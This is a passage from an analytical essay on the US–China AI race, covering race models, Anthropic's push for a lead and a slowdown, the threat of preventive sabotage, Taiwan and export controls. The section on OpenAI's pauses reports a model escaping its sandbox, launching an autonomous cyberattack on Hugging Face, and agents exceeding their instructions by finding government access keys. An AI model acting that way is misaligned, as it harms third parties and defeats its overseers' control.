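In the Armstrong model, a two-year lead and a six-month delay give a Δ of 4, far more than the leader needs. But the actual lead is six to nine months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it and return the United States to the level race that Amodei wanted to avoid. His argument is sound for a two-year lead but much weaker for the actual one, which helps to explain why he keeps asking for stricter controls.

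Amodei and his company, Anthropic, also want the lead for reasons other than safety. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for proactive development and strong export controls to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 and argues that democracies must lead to shape the rules for AI. It believes democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

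In 2026 Amodei began to ask for the caution that the lead was supposed to pay for. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that failed. The same essay called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. It compared a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

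In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November follow-up, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. He also argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models, and rejected the idea that it is a fixed probability. The race models likewise assume that precautions affect the risk, since otherwise skipping them would do no harm.

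Amodei would give up only some of the lead. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is consistent with his 2025 reasoning, because a slowdown uses up some of the lead, while an open-ended pause by one side would use up all of it.

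Slower progress would serve Anthropic's commercial interest, as it would that of any company already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its American rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf grants that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection does not weaken the case for government testing, which Amodei had proposed in his June essay.

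### What the follower sees

A policy of staying ahead could increase the follower's enmity, *e*, which limits the leader's safety in the two-team calculation. In the secure-lead argument, however, China is mainly a competitor to outrun. If the leader doubles its advantage from 0.2 to 0.4, and this alarms the follower enough to raise *e* from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4 (0.2/0.5 before and 0.4/1 after) and the risk stays at 60%. If the lead grew by less, or the enmity by more, the risk would go up.

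In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if its rival gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A frightened follower might cut its own testing, steal the leader's models or even consider a preventive attack. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

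In his September essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down, but he also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To Beijing, a slowdown combined with a tighter chip embargo looks like an attempt to keep China in second place permanently. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement with that result.

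Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, argues more broadly that Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies creates the arms race he then cites as a reason to hurry. This criticism has some merit, but it doesn't answer his central point. Countries that fear a Chinese lead have some reason to, just as China has some reason to fear an American one. If Washington gave up its advantage to reassure Beijing, the two countries could end up level and still hostile. In the Armstrong model, tied teams with any enmity at all take no safety precautions.

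There is little evidence that being behind has made Chinese developers less careful. Amodei and ChinaTalk discussed DeepSeek's model producing information about bioweapons, which would be consistent with a company skimping on safeguards because it is behind. But a young company might also have weak safeguards because it lacks staff or experience, or because its government cares more about other dangers.

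### China as a reason not to regulate

Many American leaders have used China to argue against safety rules, both when they thought the United States was far ahead and when they thought it might fall behind. If the secure-lead argument is right, an American lead should make them more willing to accept such rules.

The habit of citing China to argue against regulation is older than the race for AGI. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in fields such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer, which recounts the testimony, also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that the greatest single risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump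 had been right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had promised to revoke the order before R1 came out, so the competition that R1 revealed can't have been his reason, and Sacks was using China to justify the decision after the fact.

Technology companies and investors have funded groups that argue some AI regulation would help China. The American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China in 2025, and its head warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. A political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

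The warning that China would jump ahead has some merit. Amodei, who supports regulation, told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" as an objection to slowing down alone. Its strength against a particular rule depends on how much the rule would delay development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1% to 2% in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute. If those figures are right, competition with China is a poor reason to reject safety tests. The estimate doesn't cover a long halt in development, though according to the blog, most people who want one are asking for both sides to halt.

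When Amodei and his rivals backed a slowdown in September 2026, critics immediately objected that it would help China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump against the plan. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump telling reporters later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His reason was that the country was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Amodei had hoped that a lead would allow more caution, but Trump treated caution as a risk to that lead.

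Fear of China makes regulation politically harder, but governments have still acted in some cases. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information, as Amodei notes in the June essay. That same month, the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. The Trump administration was therefore willing to hold back the country's strongest models over a specific danger, even while it rejected a general slowdown.

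It is harder to say how much regulation the race has prevented. Companies usually resist rules that cost them money. If the rivalry ended, they might lose their best argument against regulation, but they would have others and might keep lobbying.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 was a more direct test of the race models. The company twice stopped work on its most advanced AI models, even though it had strong competitors at home and its government was urging the industry on.

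The first pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) linked the decision to an attack that OpenAI's AI had carried out by itself on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI had planned to pause only part of its training for two weeks.

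In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another they copied freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, the company announced a second pause. Condon quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expecting to have to stop again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

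These decisions count against the bleakest version of the race model. OpenAI and its American rivals are so close that Δ between them is near zero. If each saw a rival's success as a disaster, the model would predict almost no safety from OpenAI. But a company that comes second can still make a great deal of money, so *e* between companies is well below 1. A company also suffers more than its rivals when its own AI breaks into someone else's computers. And by the time of the second pause, OpenAI's main competitors had said they wanted to slow down too, which made them less likely to exploit it.

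The pauses also came after things had gone wrong. Competition may already have led OpenAI to train and test powerful agents before it could contain them. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down, so the company had reasons to stop besides its own restraint. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop under competitive pressure once a danger becomes visible, but they give much less reason to expect it to stop for a danger that has not yet caused an incident.

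The pauses are weak evidence for the secure-lead argument. They happened while American models were ahead of Chinese ones, which fits the argument, but OpenAI tied its return to work to safeguards, and the president was citing the lead over China as a reason to keep going. The pauses also lasted less than a month in total, so even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have used up less than a sixth of a six-month lead. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the laboratories' agreement on a slowdown a rare moment, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Those forces would be much harder to resist during a pause of six months or a year, which could erase the United States' whole lead.

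## Could fear of losing lead to an attack or a war over Taiwan?

A laboratory that falls behind can cut its testing short or give up, but a government can also attack the leader. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI industry to stop it from winning a race. The case for expecting such an attack rests on reasoning, expert judgement and war games, although the 2026 war with Iran showed what happens when a state fires on data centres.

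### Why a state might strike first

Leaders may start a war they don't want if they expect to be worse off by waiting. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND gives Japan in 1941 as an example, and thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in AI. His essay appears in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

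A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it need not be an invasion. Mueller lists data centres, chip plants, power supplies, AI models and researchers as possible targets. The means range from missiles to hacking and assassination.

The stronger side could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its lead. But a promise is credible only if breaking it carries a penalty, and no one could penalise a country that dominates all others. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers one solution, in which the United States trains its AI to refuse to help topple foreign governments. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

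A simple calculation shows when an attack might look worthwhile. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it. Attacking would add a loss of 20 from retaliation and the risk of a wider war, but would have a 50% chance of removing the threat. If the chance of domination without an attack is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*. Attacking has an expected loss of 20 + 50*p*, which is smaller when *p* is above 40%.

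Now suppose the government doesn't know whether its rival is close to a breakthrough. If the rival is close, *p* is 60%, and if it is far away, *p* is 10%. If the government thinks these equally likely, *p* averages 35% and it waits. If a new intelligence report makes it 70% sure that the rival is close, the average rises to 45%. Attacking now then has an expected loss of 42.5, compared with 45 for never attacking, so the government attacks, despite a 30% chance that the rival is far from a breakthrough.

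It would do better to wait a few months, find out more, and attack only if the rival turned out to be close, a plan with an expected loss of 38. Uncertainty alone is therefore a reason to wait, but it becomes a reason to attack when leaders believe they are about to lose their chance, perhaps because the rival is moving its chips underground or because AI is improving faster than spies can report.

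Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a fast AI race is more dangerous than a slow one. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each side is guessing about the other, so a fast and open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He points out that Cold War governments had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and he worries that governments would have no time to check their guesses about each other.

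Leaders act on their estimate of *p*, so their beliefs about AI matter more than the technology's true state. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes such attacks more likely. The newsletter Import AI concluded from their work that convincing leaders AI will be enormously powerful may make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he concedes that companies looking for investors have every reason to oversell it.

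Beijing may not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it needs, and try to use the technology better than they do. Mueller notes that sabotage would get in the way of that plan. The plan also fits China's current emphasis on using AI in factories and services.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes turning this danger into a source of stability. It calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, neither side makes a bid for superintelligence because the other would sabotage the project first. The saboteur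 could start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, escalate to cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed both that this stand-off was already taking shape and that governments should make it more orderly. Delaney, an analyst, gives the first claim about a 25% chance of coming true, which is the product of three guesses. He puts 70% on China expecting to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts 60% on Chinese sabotage that sets American AI back by half a year or more, and if that happens, 60% on Washington giving way. The same guesses imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and Washington does not give way, which is the outcome most likely to end in war.

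Critics object first that nobody would know when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists this clear red line as one reason mutual assured destruction (MAD) works. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others.

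Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a usable red line exists at the point where AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that a vague line can also deter. American generals, for example, have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

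A red line against attacking power grids is a weak comparison for one on AI development. A rival can easily stay far from attacking a grid, but AI companies move closer to automating AI research through their ordinary work. Anthropic's model already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and no particular share above that would be an obvious signal for Beijing to act.

A saboteur also has to find the project and be able to damage it. Jason Ross Arnold stresses in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* how hard it is to see what a rival is building. Mazarr adds that each country has hundreds of AI sites, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state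 could cut off the supply of chips. Both sides may be right, because spoiling one training run is far easier than holding back a whole industry for years.

Better security could make the stand-off more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like drastic escalation. But weak security also helps thieves and terrorists, and keeping advanced AI away from them is another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

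Another objection, made by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in an earlier RAND commentary, is that the threatened penalty is too small. A state that obeys the threat gives up its AI project, while one that defies it may lose the project to sabotage but has some chance of keeping it, so defiance looks like the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a defiant state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would give rivals grounds for harsher action.

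Mazarr's most serious charge is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM makes striking first the policy. He and his colleagues feared that governments watching each other for a moment they can't define would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two doctrines differ, and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They say building superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without MAIM.

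If MAIM does not work like MAD, the decades without nuclear war are no evidence that it would keep the peace. The record of sabotage is more relevant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects. But Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, and Germany was already at war with the Allies, so none of the cases shows how a nuclear great power would react to repeated attacks on its most valuable industry.

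Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that data centres be spread out and protected so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or restricting the race. Protecting data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave projects exposed. Protection makes more sense if AI improves gradually, because rivals would fear a protected project that could suddenly produce superintelligence. Mazarr thinks that so far neither government expects such a leap.

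### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The case for a preventive attack assumes that the winner of the AI race could dominate even a country with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, thinks this is unlikely. An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would have to find and destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, without having rehearsed against the real target.

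Suppose the defender has 300 warheads and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each warhead, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives. These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, so they would overstate the chance that some survive if a single cyberattack could disable the whole force. Fearon suggests keeping nuclear command systems off any network to prevent this. A country could also get round a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities.

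Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either view yet, but the earlier calculation depends heavily on which is right. If nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, its loss might be 30 instead of 100. An attack with a 50% chance of success would then reduce the expected loss by at most 15 but cause a loss of 20, so it would never be worthwhile.

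Nuclear weapons do less to prevent small attacks. Suppose a secret cyberattack has a 10% chance of working, and the expected harm to the attacker is only 2 because the victim may never find out who did it. With a loss of 100 at stake, the attack becomes worthwhile once *p* passes 20%, half the level that would justify the bigger attack. Mueller considers great-power wars the easiest to deter and small, deniable attacks the hardest. He warns that a small attack can grow into a large war if the victim discovers it.

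### Taiwan's chips as a target

Taiwan's chip plants give Beijing a way to hurt American AI without attacking the United States. Triolo therefore warns in The Cairo Review that Beijing might move against Taiwan if American companies seemed close to AGI.

Timing is a problem for this argument. A blockade or invasion would cut off the supply of new chips but leave those already in American data centres running. If AGI were only weeks away, an attack would come too late to stop it. An attack makes more sense if the race still has years to run, but Beijing would then also have more time to catch up peacefully.

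Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) describe this slower version in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. TSMC opened a plant in Arizona in late 2024 and has committed over $100 billion to expanding in the United States. When they wrote, chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns them into finished products, and they didn't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. If Beijing wanted to use Taiwan to slow American AI, it would do more damage before then than after.

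Many people think Taiwan's importance will instead keep China from attacking, because a war would cut off chips that China needs too. This is known as the "silicon shield" theory. American export controls have weakened the shield, since China has less to lose from a war if it can't buy the best Taiwanese chips anyway. The Arizona plants could reduce what Beijing would gain by cutting off Taiwan, but they could also give Washington one less reason to defend the island.

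There is some evidence that people in Beijing have thought about seizing TSMC. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist at an influential Chinese government think tank, publicly called for China to do so if the West imposed sanctions, according to Domino Theory's *the feedback loop driving the taiwan crisis*. But Chen was talking about sanctions, months before the first big American chip controls. China's largest exercises around Taiwan in decades followed that August, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. She discussed chips there, but a visit by such a senior American politician was enough by itself to provoke Beijing.

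China would have reasons to use force even without AI. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, and Taiwanese voters increasingly reject it. Xi Jinping has ordered the military to be ready for an invasion by 2027. The party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and in 2028 both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections. Beijing also has reasons to wait, such as a weak economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces, troops with little combat experience, and the risk of war with the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will matter most in the decision, even if AI adds to the pressure.

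Triolo's claim therefore describes a possible scenario. It would become more credible if Chinese leaders began to say that AGI is imminent or that second place would be permanent. For now, AI is more likely to affect when Beijing acts, or how much risk it accepts, than to cause a war by itself.

### What war games have found

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which experts have played out some of these situations, with teams representing the main actors in the AI race, including governments such as China's and the United States'. In the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. They also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable, which is directly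 relevant to Taiwan.

These results show that informed players can persuade themselves to attack. They are weak evidence of how often real leaders would do so, because the game makes AI central to every decision and players don't face the consequences of a war.

War games about Taiwan usually begin with the political dispute. *Red Kraken*, a game by the Washington think tank CSIS, is set in summer 2027, when China effectively quarantines the island. A bipartisan group played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. Beijing aimed to move against Taiwan, delay American forces and put political pressure on the US government. AI was a tool in this crisis but did not cause it.

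Azure Dragon, an exercise described by the Heritage Foundation, found that intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war, though this would not automatically become an all-out exchange. The organisers then ran more simulations with a language model trained on data from the exercise, so agreement between the two would add little independent support.

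### Data centres under fire in the Iran war

Iranian drones attacked American data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 war with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July, Iran said it had also destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles.

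*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain data centres or one of its three groups of sites in the Emirates. Customers who had stored their data only there lost it permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). By then OpenAI had not signed a lease at a huge planned data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, although officials had announced the company as the first tenant.

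Iran does not appear to have attacked Gulf data centers to slow AI development. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, treats the attacks as part of a campaign to inflict economic pain that also struck refineries and tourist sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on the American military's use of the facilities. On either account, these were wartime attacks on a stronger enemy's assets, not the preventive attack that MAIM describes.

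The strikes show that drones can put a large data centre out of action for months. They also weaken one reason to think China would hold back, namely that states don't fire on civilian computing sites. But the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran, while most American AI sites are an ocean away from China, in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A war over Taiwan that began for political reasons would be a closer parallel. Mueller expects that either side might then attack the other's AI industry, to force concessions or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

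## What has happened when each side used its chokepoints?

Since 2022, the United States and China have each repeatedly withheld goods that the other needs, but neither has openly attacked the other's AI industry. Economic coercion therefore has by far the longest record of the three forms of technological brinkmanship.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, and the G7 democracies and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. China's best-known chokepoint is rare earths, 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Manufacturers use some of them in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and hard drives. China mines more than 60% of the world's supply and has about 90% of the refining capacity, according to *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth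 deal confirmed* (2026). It also makes around 90% of the magnets, and accounts for 99% of primary production of gallium, a metal used in some chips and military electronics.

### Chip controls and the first mineral ban

The American controls of 7 October 2022 covered three levels of the chip industry. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes them as cutting off China's access to advanced chips, the software and machines for designing and making those chips, and the components China would need to build the machines.

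Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its banned chips with slower links between chips. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, so slower links slow training, though DeepSeek was still able to train with H800s. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and on their performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces this sequence, in which each rule led to a new chip just below the limit.

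According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Biden administration extended the controls on 2 December 2024 to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that Americans need a licence to supply.

China retaliated the same month by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and imposing stricter checks on graphite. Until then, it had mostly responded to chip controls by trying to replace American chips, but this time it used a chokepoint of its own specifically against the United States.

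### The trade war of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners, and China began to require licences for exports of certain rare earths. A licence system is more flexible than a ban because officials can approve one buyer in a week and leave another waiting for months, without having to announce that they are punishing anyone.

In the same month the United States told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. In May Washington imposed a similar requirement on chip-design software, then dropped it in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. By the end of August it had also approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials objected that the United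 States had always refused to bargain over controls it had justified on security grounds.

Beijing responded to the H20 by raising security concerns about the chip. It also effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in September declared that the company had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust approval. The Congressional Research Service interprets the antitrust finding as pressure on Nvidia to supply better chips. The finding could also be meant to protect Chinese chipmakers, which had gained customers while Nvidia was shut out.

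The sharpest escalation came in the autumn. In late September the United States introduced the 50% Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to firms at least half owned by companies on the Entity List. On 9 October China announced far wider rare-earth rules, which covered products with even trace amounts of Chinese material (Baskaran, 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). It also added industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology to its controls. The American chip rules already applied to foreign companies that used American technology, and China was now claiming much the same power over foreign companies that used its minerals.

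### A truce that left the older controls in place

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. China paused its October rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the United States paused the Affiliates Rule. Trump also said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20. In January 2026 his government began to consider applications case by case.

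The White House said after Busan that China had promised to "effectively eliminate" all its current and proposed mineral controls, but the licences introduced in April 2025 stayed. The American claims were more modest after the next summit, in Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about limits on the sale of rare-earth processing equipment and technology. The statement gave exact figures for aircraft and farm goods but no quantities or deadlines for minerals. China's Commerce Ministry left rare earths out of its summary, according to Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report.

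By then makers of cars and consumer electronics were getting licences, but companies in fields with military uses still faced delays. Shortages of yttrium, which goes into heat-resistant coatings for aircraft engines, and of scandium, used in chipmaking, were hurting American industry. Indium matters more directly to AI because one of its compounds is essential for lasers and for chips that carry data as light, which companies are beginning to install in AI data centres. In the 14 months after China put indium on its control list in February 2025, Chinese shipments of it to the United States fell by 77% compared with the same period a year earlier. Triolo warned that slow or political licensing could delay expansion at Coherent, an American company with 40% of the market for these optical components.

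On 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of expiring in November. He hoped for "a bigger deal" but didn't promise one (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The two governments put the extension into effect in early November, when Washington renewed its suspension of the Affiliates Rule (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room*, 2026) and Beijing renewed its suspension of the October 2025 mineral rules (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

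### The American rule of November 2026

The truce did not address a large gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. American officials began reviewing these rentals in August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

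On 16 November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its terms:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply a significant volume of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
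- Data centres that already supply such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions.
- Exporters also need a licence for most advanced chips going to five countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America where officials see a high risk of smuggling.
- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to get advanced chips made by factories abroad.
- Systems that recommend products or videos to users are exempt from the remote-access rule.

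The threshold for "significant" is low compared with the many thousands of chips that leading developers use to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A Chinese company can't avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of several linked data centres, because the rule adds them together.

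American politics helps explain the timing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts how the Democrats won Congress on 3 November. Leaks then exposed the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned. The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore responsible for negotiating the truce while also helping to write the measure most likely to break it.

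China responded the next day. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). The ministry also asked for talks and said the rule broke agreements between the two leaders. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

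On the same day, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without explaining the decision, that the company had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October. On 23 November the United States added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

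Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force.

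The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, 2022–2024 | In force, with case-by-case licences for the H200 |
| US 50% Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
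| China's rare-earth licences, April 2025 | In force |
| China's wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### Was this brinkmanship?

In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a government raises a danger it doesn't fully control to make the other side give way first. The US export controls of October 2022 don't fit this description. The United States wanted to slow China's AI and chip industries, and Beijing could not have ended the controls by making concessions. The harm was also fairly predictable, at least compared with the risk of war.

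The events of 2025 fit better, because both governments were bargaining and imposed restrictions they could lift in return for a concession. China's rules of October 2025 also had some of the uncertainty that Schelling had in mind. If thousands of foreign manufacturers had needed Beijing's permission to use traces of Chinese material, nobody could have known which factories would stop first or how their governments would react.

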